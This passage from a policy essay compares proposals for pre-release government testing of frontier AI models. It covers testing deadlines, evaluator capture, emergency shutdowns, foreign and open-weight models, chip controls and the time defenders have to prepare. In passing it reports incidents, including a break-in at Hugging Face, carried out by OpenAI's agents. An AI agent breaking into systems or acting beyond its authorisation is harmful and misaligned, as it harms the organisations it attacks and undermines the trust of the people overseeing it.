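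Federal legislation could remove some of these duties. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing their own rules on frontier developers' risk disclosures, audits and incident reports. It might therefore prevent a state from requiring outside tests before release, though it would not require them itself. OpenAI also wants a single national standard. ARI would let states go further than federal law, as would Amodei in most areas. Anthropic's draft bill would override some state laws, but Cimino said the company would rewrite that part to give states a larger role.

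### Whether the testers can keep up

The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, criticizes OpenAI's deadline because it makes the requirement only as strong as CAISI's capacity to test models. Suppose five companies each release a major model every two months, and a CAISI team needs four weeks to test one. Testing all 30 models a year would take 120 weeks of work, which three teams could easily manage if the releases were evenly spaced. But companies often release a model in response to a rival's. If four models arrived in the same week, the fourth would have to wait four weeks for a team. With a 30-day deadline, its developer could release it after about two days of testing.

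OpenAI proposes building up CAISI before the requirement starts. Sexton wants Congress to give it at least $100 million a year, up from about $15 million now. Private testers could add capacity, but ARI says that no healthy market for them exists yet. ARI would move to private verifiers only in subjects where the government had certified that enough of them were qualified, and would have the government keep doing a share of the examinations permanently. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks that with only about five companies to cover, government testing might be faster as well as more independent.

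A deadline is still useful, because without one an underfunded agency could hold up every model indefinitely. If the quick tests had found nothing unusual by the deadline, the developer could release the model. If they had found an ability above the danger level, the agency could have one fixed extension. The testing period should start only when testers have working access, or a company could gain by handing over its model late and answering questions slowly.

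### Who writes the rules and pays the examiners

Three of the seven designs come from companies that the designs would regulate, and a fourth comes from the head of Google's AI laboratory. Hot Air argues that Anthropic wants rules that would slow its competitors, enforced by outside experts who have financial and personal ties to its founders. It also objects that Anthropic's proposed computing threshold is about a hundredth of what today's frontier models use, so it would cover smaller companies.

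The complaint about small companies is mostly wrong, because Anthropic's published framework applies only to developers that also have more than $500 million in annual AI revenue or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. The concern about experts is better founded, even if Hot Air is wrong that Anthropic and its associates control them. Few people outside the large developers can test these models, and many of these people have worked for the developers or taken money from them.

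An evaluator paid by the companies it tests can lose income by giving a bad report. If it has five equal clients and one leaves, it loses a fifth of its income. Anthropic's draft would forbid payments that depend on the result, but the client could still choose a more lenient evaluator next time. ARI would send all fees through a fund run by the regulator, limit how much of a verifier's income could come from one company, and rotate the examiners. In the final phase of ARI's plan, the government would choose one of the two verifiers for each subject. Anthropic's framework similarly suggests assigning highly rated evaluators at random in the most important cases.

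Hassabis's body would need further protection against capture by the industry, which would provide most of its money and probably help design its first tests. He proposes including independent experts and representatives of open-source developers on its board, and eventually using private tests written without the companies' help. The FRONTIER Act would have the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, report every year on whether verifiers were still independent. These reports would detect capture sooner than occasional scandals would, but Congress would still have to act on them.

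A baseline would make lenient testers easier to find. The regulator could give every tester the same few reference models, without saying which was which. A tester that scored all of them 100 points lower than the other testers did would have to explain its method before anyone relied on its assessment of a new model.

### Delay for the people who defend networks

Holding back a model that is good at finding software flaws also keeps it from the people who would fix them. If open-weight models match its hacking ability after six months, a 30-day test takes up a sixth of the time defenders have to prepare.

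Sexton would reduce this drawback by giving trusted defenders of critical infrastructure access first. OpenAI's blueprint would let companies share models with outside evaluators and testing partners before or during the CAISI review. Both proposals are sensible, but each extra partner is another place from which someone could steal or misuse the model, and a company could avoid the wait by calling thousands of customers "testing partners". The law would have to limit the number of partners or define who qualifies.

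Early access does little for a small hospital with no security team, because it has to wait for a software supplier to use the model to find a flaw and issue a patch. Delay is also hardest to justify when a free model can already do the same things. Testers could use the baseline to identify these cases and finish testing them quickly.

### A veto in the wrong hands

The shutdown of Fable 5 gives critics of a government veto their best example. Sexton says the order was not based on any systematic finding that Fable 5 was riskier than other models, and asks whether officials would have done the same to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which he considers similarly capable. But he reaches the opposite conclusion to the critics, arguing that the government already has a veto and the choice is whether to use it with or without known rules.

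Commerce kept its controls on Fable 5 for 18 days without going to court. Under ARI's blueprint, officials could have shut off the model immediately, but would have had 72 hours to ask a court for more time. Under the FRONTIER Act, a single provisional order, which can last 45 days, could have covered all 18 days, though Anthropic could have demanded a quick hearing where the Commerce Secretary would have had to justify the order. Under Anthropic's draft bill, Commerce would have needed a judge's order first. OpenAI's blueprint would have given CAISI no power to stop the model.

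Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI considers Anthropic's draft bill weaker than the FRONTIER Act on emergency shutdowns, but he says a weaker power might make sense for someone who doesn't trust the president to use it responsibly. thezvi, who reports Bullock's view in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, disagrees because some mistakes with AI could be permanent. thezvi wants the government to be able to stop a model first and argue about it in court afterwards.

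ARI's version seems the best compromise. A mistaken order would delay a company by three days before the government had to defend it, while a missed emergency could do far more harm. A court might still take weeks to rule, so the length of the extension matters. ARI says the order should lapse if no ruling comes within a fixed period, but does not specify the period.

Neither bill clearly prevents Commerce from repeating what it did in June. The FRONTIER Act would be the only way for federal officials to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk, but the June letter relied on export law and the danger of foreign military use. Cimino says Anthropic's draft would not replace export controls either. An administration that wanted to punish a company could therefore ignore the new procedure and use export controls, unless Congress limited both.

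### Where a shared baseline would enter

Hassabis's design depends most directly on a baseline. A model would count as "Frontier-class" if it exceeded certain scores on a set of benchmarks, which the standards body would update perhaps every quarter. The definition could apply to open and closed models from any country, so the body would have to measure foreign models too, though their developers might not comply.

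Amodei's outline needs a common scale for the thresholds at which safeguards become compulsory. Its waiting period also requires someone to judge when a model is "significantly more capable" than the last one. To catch gradual improvement, the agency would again have to compare each new model with the last one that went through the process. Scores for American models would be enough to apply the thresholds and the waiting period, but not to decide how much time the United States could spare for them.

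The FRONTIER Act could start without a baseline, because it selects companies by computing power, revenue and spending. But the Commerce Secretary could need one to justify an order. For weapons, the bill counts only assistance that is "not publicly available", and a company could argue that a free Chinese model already provides the same help. Another clause excludes information only if people can get it from a source "other than a foundation model", which suggests that help also available from a rival model would still count. Congress should settle which reading applies before a court has to. If help from free models is treated as publicly available, the Secretary would need up-to-date measurements of what those models can do.

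OpenAI's blueprint and Third Way's could also work without comparing countries. CAISI could test each model and report its abilities, but readers would not know whether those abilities were new. Sexton's demand for equal treatment requires at least a comparison between American companies. So does Anthropic's framework, which would hold all models of equivalent capability to the same standards. Without measurements, a company that thought officials had singled it out would have trouble proving it.

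Of these designs, ARI's blueprint depends least on a shared baseline. It covers companies based on their computing power and spending, at least at first, and requires them to be examined against fixed standards. It also forbids lowering the public's safety margins, so the government could not relax those standards just because a free model had caught up.

OpenAI makes the clearest case for governments to measure AI capabilities together. It wants the network of AI institutes to develop common ways of measuring progress towards AI that improves itself, because competition could intensify if nobody knows how far the others have got. The same argument for common knowledge applies to hacking. OpenAI says policymakers don't yet have a reliable measure of AI's ability to improve itself.

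## Applying the rule to foreign models and to weights already published

A government can make a developer wait for a test only if the developer is within its jurisdiction, and once anyone has published a model's weights, no government can get all the copies back. American officials could not have made Moonshot delay publishing Kimi K3's weights in July 2026. Once the weights were out, they could test the model, discourage its use or try to make the next one harder to build.

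The voluntary American testing framework of August 2026 does not try to solve this problem. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the unpublished text explicitly exempts open models once their developers have released them. The framework also depends on companies wanting good relations with the US government, which is not a priority for most Chinese developers.

Governments still have other levers, but each has gaps:

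| Lever | What it can reach | What it can't reach |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions on market access | Foreign developers that want customers in the country | Developers with no business there, and copies people already have |
| Duties on cloud hosts and app stores | Companies that offer the model to the public | People who run it on their own hardware or use a foreign host |
| Procurement bans | Government agencies and their contractors | Everyone else |
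| Chip and compute controls | The training of future models | Models that already exist |
| Agreements between states | Decisions about release, before the weights are public | Governments that don't sign or don't comply |

### Conditions on market access

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based. Publishing the weights for free does not exempt a model with systemic risk, so the strictest rules can cover Chinese open-weight models. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), citing Epoch AI, puts the largest training runs behind released Chinese models at about 2 × 10^25 operations, or about twice the EU's threshold.

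The European Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. It sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that some went to developers of advanced models and covered security, independent evaluations and monitoring. The Commission did not name the recipients. Other requests went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

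Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) reports that in September, after several incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said the EU could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases. This threat is credible for a closed model, because the developer can cut off European customers. The developer of an open-weight model can delete the files from its own page, and European hosts can stop offering them, but copies on private computers keep working. The AI Office may also lack the staff to use its powers often. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that calls the office's projected staffing inadequate and recommends at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

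Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) proposes a similar condition for the United States. Every sufficiently capable model, foreign or domestic, would have to pass tests for hacking, biological weapons and loss of human control before entering the market. China already makes foreign developers pass its own content checks, so it would have little basis for calling this requirement unusual. Officials could test an open-weight model without the developer's help, and the law could make the first company that wants to sell access wait for the result. Private users could still download the model in the meantime.

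### Cloud hosts, app stores and government buyers

Few businesses own the dozens of chips that a model like Kimi K3 needs, so most rent access from a cloud company. This gives a government considerable influence over commercial use of these models within its borders. In 2025, the White House considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reports that officials who feared stifling innovation blocked both this idea and a plan to put Chinese developers on a trade blacklist.

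After K3's release, officials discussed banning American cloud companies from doing business with Chinese developers of open models. They backed off after protests from Silicon Valley, according to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. CAISI found GLM-5.3 to be the most capable open-weight model at hacking. Less than three weeks later, on 6 October, Amazon's cloud service began offering the model and sharing the revenue with Z.ai, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times' *China-US co-op promising in tech, risk management*.

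Amazon's decision is less alarming than it sounds, because a cloud host can still block abuse. A ban could push some users towards private copies, which nobody can monitor. It would also take useful tools from defenders. When Hugging Face investigated the break-in by OpenAI's agents, safeguards on closed American models stopped it from using them to analyse the attack data, so it ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers instead. Requiring cloud hosts to keep logs, check large customers and filter out obvious attacks would preserve more of the benefit than a ban.

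Hosts don't necessarily test the models they offer. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* notes that Microsoft's documentation leaves customers to evaluate Chinese open-weight models themselves. The essay proposes starting with public tests and voluntary standards, then using the results to justify restrictions under a Commerce Department programme that covers foreign technology. The department used that programme in 2024 to ban Kaspersky's antivirus software, because Russian law could compel the company to help the intelligence services. In 2025 it issued a broader rule against certain connected-car technology from Chinese and Russian suppliers. Restrictions on AI could likewise target a single developer, such as Moonshot, or a whole class of models.

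App stores offer less control. Removing a chatbot's app makes it harder to install on a phone, but people can usually reach the same service through a browser, and anyone running the weights privately doesn't need the app.

Governments have the most control over what they buy. In June 2026, the US Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products and stop buying them. CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* reports that agencies can request exceptions for critical work. The Defense Department and the Director of National Intelligence issued similar orders. The civilian order is broader because it also covers products that other companies developed using DeepSeek's models, according to Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026).

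The orders name only DeepSeek, and several of the reasons given for the civilian order, such as data storage in China, apply to DeepSeek's own service but not to weights on an agency's servers. In November, two House committee chairmen asked for a wider ban covering all Chinese models in federal systems and sensitive infrastructure. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports that their investigation found Airbnb, DoorDash and the developer of the coding tool Cursor were using Chinese models. The wider ban would protect agencies and infrastructure operators from weaknesses in the models they use, but it would not stop an attacker from downloading one.

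### Chips and agreements with China

Chip controls can make the next model harder to train. In November, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended them to Chinese companies that rent American chips in other countries, a practice that BIS (2026) describes as a way around existing restrictions. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) reports that, under the new rule, suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that gives Chinese companies more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* puts that at about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips.

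This unit multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each number it processes. At 16 bits, the limit is 7.5 × 10^17 operations a second at peak, or 3 × 10^17 if the chips achieve 40% of their peak. At the lower rate, a training run of 2 × 10^25 operations, like China's largest, would take a little over two years. But 330 chips could run about five copies of Kimi K3 in the 64-chip configuration that Mozilla lists. The limit is therefore a much greater obstacle to training a leading model than to using an existing one.

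The new rule took effect too recently to have measurable results. Earlier controls seem to have slowed Chinese developers without stopping them. ChinaTalk reports that no released Chinese model was thought to have passed 10^26 training operations by 20 October. According to NDTV, Moonshot paused new subscriptions less than two days after launching K3 because it was short of chips. It still published the weights as planned. A White House official has accused Moonshot of getting restricted chips directly and through data centres in Thailand.

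Beijing can stop a Chinese developer from publishing a model's weights, and on 16 October it proposed rules that might block publication in some cases. ChinaTalk explains that developers would need a licence to export a large model's core technology, including its weights, if the model used more than 10^26 training operations, had more than 2 trillion parameters, or ranked in the world's top ten on leading evaluations. The Commerce Ministry said it wanted to keep attackers from misusing models against critical infrastructure, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

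The rules may be weak. The draft exempts technology that is already public and promises easier procedures, such as automatic licences, for open-source exports. ChinaTalk notes that developers have a reason to publish large models before the rules become final. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described them as a proposal on 3 December. The top-ten threshold also depends on rankings that often differ. If China helped to build a shared baseline, its regulators would have a steadier measure.

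The United States and China have so far agreed on much less. At their September summit, they agreed to hold a dialogue on AI risks and set up a channel for reporting incidents. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) notes that neither includes enforcement or verification. Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, told VOA (*US, China plan AI incident channel*) that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the two governments would then have to agree on which incidents to share. The channel could reduce confusion after an accident, but it doesn't commit either country to testing a model before release. An agreement to require such testing would be more useful than any of the other options, because each government would be restraining developers it controls.

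### Whether testing gives away the lead

David Sacks, an AI investor who advises the White House, argued the day after Kimi K3's launch that America was "tying itself in knots", partly by pushing for federal agencies to approve models before release. He warned that "the rest of the world won't play by our rules", according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, wrote that America's lead over China had seemingly shrunk from months to weeks.

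Sacks is right that an American mandate would not make Moonshot wait. But K3 is poor evidence that testing makes America lose its lead, since no American law required outside tests before release when K3 appeared. The AI researcher Gary Marcus similarly accepts in *An open letter to David Sacks* that China is catching up, but denies that too much regulation is the reason. Whether a mandate would do damage in future remains an open question.

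Suppose an American model is much more capable than the best foreign one and has to wait 30 days for a test before release. If Chinese developers are four months behind, they will match it three months after its release instead of four, so the test uses up a quarter of the lead. If they are eight months behind, it uses up an eighth.

The loss doesn't grow with each model if the developer can keep working during the test. A company that would have released models in January, May and September releases them in February, June and October instead. But the delays add up if each test also postpones work on the next model:

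| What the 30-day test does | Left of a 4-month lead | Left of an 8-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| Delays each release, but not work on the next model | 3 months | 7 months |
| Finds a problem, so the release has to wait for a second 30-day test | 2 months | 6 months |
| Delays work on the next model, three times in a row | 1 month | 5 months |

In the last case, a fourth delay would use up the four-month lead. A rule that bars a company from using a new model internally until the test ends therefore shortens the lead much more than one that only delays its release. The table is also based on the assumption that Chinese developers keep their pace. If they learn from American releases, as ChinaTalk argues, some of the delay will slow them too.

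A 30-day test can also cost the developer income. If the developer has a four-month lead, a 30-day delay removes a quarter of the period in which it can charge for something nobody else gives away, and this income helps pay for the next model. Small companies may find the loss harder to bear than large ones. But testers can start on a nearly finished version while the developer prepares for launch, so the test may delay the release by less than 30 days.

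Sacks's objection is strongest for a domestic model that is no better than a free Chinese one, but the combined rule described earlier would require only a short test for such a model. If the American lead shrank to a few weeks, few new models would be far enough ahead to need the full test.

Similarly, one of IFP's criteria for AI policy is that measures should not systematically disadvantage more cautious companies and countries. That is a good reason to limit which models must wait and to give testers a firm deadline, but it doesn't justify releasing a model that is months ahead of its rivals without first testing it for a month.

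### How long defenders have to prepare

A foreign baseline is also useful to a government that does not intend to delay any model, because it helps predict when a dangerous ability will become freely available. UK AISI describes the gap between closed and open-weight models as preparation time. During that gap, defenders who can use the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards or monitoring.

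Officials forecast when an open-weight model will match a new capability by adding the measured lag to the date the capability first appeared. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 appeared in April 2026, so UK AISI's lag of four to seven months would put an open-weight equivalent between August and November. GLM-5.3 appeared in August, at the early end of that range, and could build complete exploits, but it was further behind in hacking overall.

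Past lags may not predict future ones, as UK AISI acknowledges. They were measured on models that had already caught up, and a new ability may be harder to copy than the last one. Chip controls, action against distillation or China's export rules could lengthen the lag. A Chinese company might also match an American model but keep its own weights private, so attackers would have to use a service that the company could monitor.

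The wait could also be shorter than the lag suggests. Someone could steal an American model's weights, or better agent software could make an older model good enough. Aspen Digital (2026) reports that the security researcher Niels Provos reproduced some of Mythos's findings by using better software with Anthropic's older Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 models. Officials should therefore publish a range of dates and tell hospitals and banks to prepare for the earliest.

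Even the latest date may not leave enough time. According to Aspen Digital, Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to maintainers of open-source software by 22 May, and the maintainers had fixed only 75. At the rate of the six or seven weeks since Mythos Preview's announcement, fixing the whole list would take more than ten months. That estimate is probably too pessimistic, since many of the reports were recent, but some maintainers had already asked Anthropic to slow down. The median time to completely fix a flaw that attackers are known to be using has risen from 32 days to 43, while attackers typically exploit a newly disclosed flaw within a day.

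More restrictions on models would not remove this bottleneck. Aspen Digital argues that the government should put more effort into giving defenders AI tools and people who can check the results. A baseline would help by giving officials a date to work towards. If they expect a free model to be able to attack a certain kind of hospital software by November, they can pay for engineers in June and tell hospitals to install the fixes by October.

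### Countries without a leading developer

Most countries have no frontier developer to regulate, but attackers can still use frontier models against them. A shared baseline would give these countries a warning without the cost of a large testing institute. It would also give them an independent check on what American and Chinese companies claim about the models they sell.

A decision in Washington or Beijing could cut these countries off from models. The American controls of June 2026 cut off Fable 5's users everywhere. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) reports that many Indian businesses build on open weights from DeepSeek and Alibaba, and that China's draft export rules could affect future releases. If models were scored on the same tests, an Indian bank that lost one could quickly find the closest replacement for its work.

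In return, a country would have to rely on tests that others designed and ran, at least at first. It could check some of them by running 100 hacking tasks on five open-weight models, which would cost about $50,000, plus staff, at the earlier estimate of $10,000 per model. If its scores matched the shared ones, it would have more reason to trust the scores for closed models it could not test. Sagar Vishnoi, co-founder of the Indian organisation Future Shift Labs, told NDTV that countries like India should build their own trusted evaluation and computing capacity rather than try to copy frontier models. Such countries could also contribute tests in their own languages and reports of attacks on their networks.

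The United States may ask for more than that, including help in enforcing its chip controls. The November rule requires licences for most exports of advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. Singapore helped lead all three of the testing network's joint exercises, so the United States is restricting a country whose testers it has relied on. Such countries will be more willing to cooperate if they get something in return, such as easier licences for data centres that check their customers.

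The essay *Test, Standardize, Restrict* suggests bringing evaluators from India, Israel, the Netherlands, Poland and Taiwan into joint assessments. They would need to receive the results as early as the larger partners do, because a country that learns of a dangerous ability only when the weights are public has no time to prepare.
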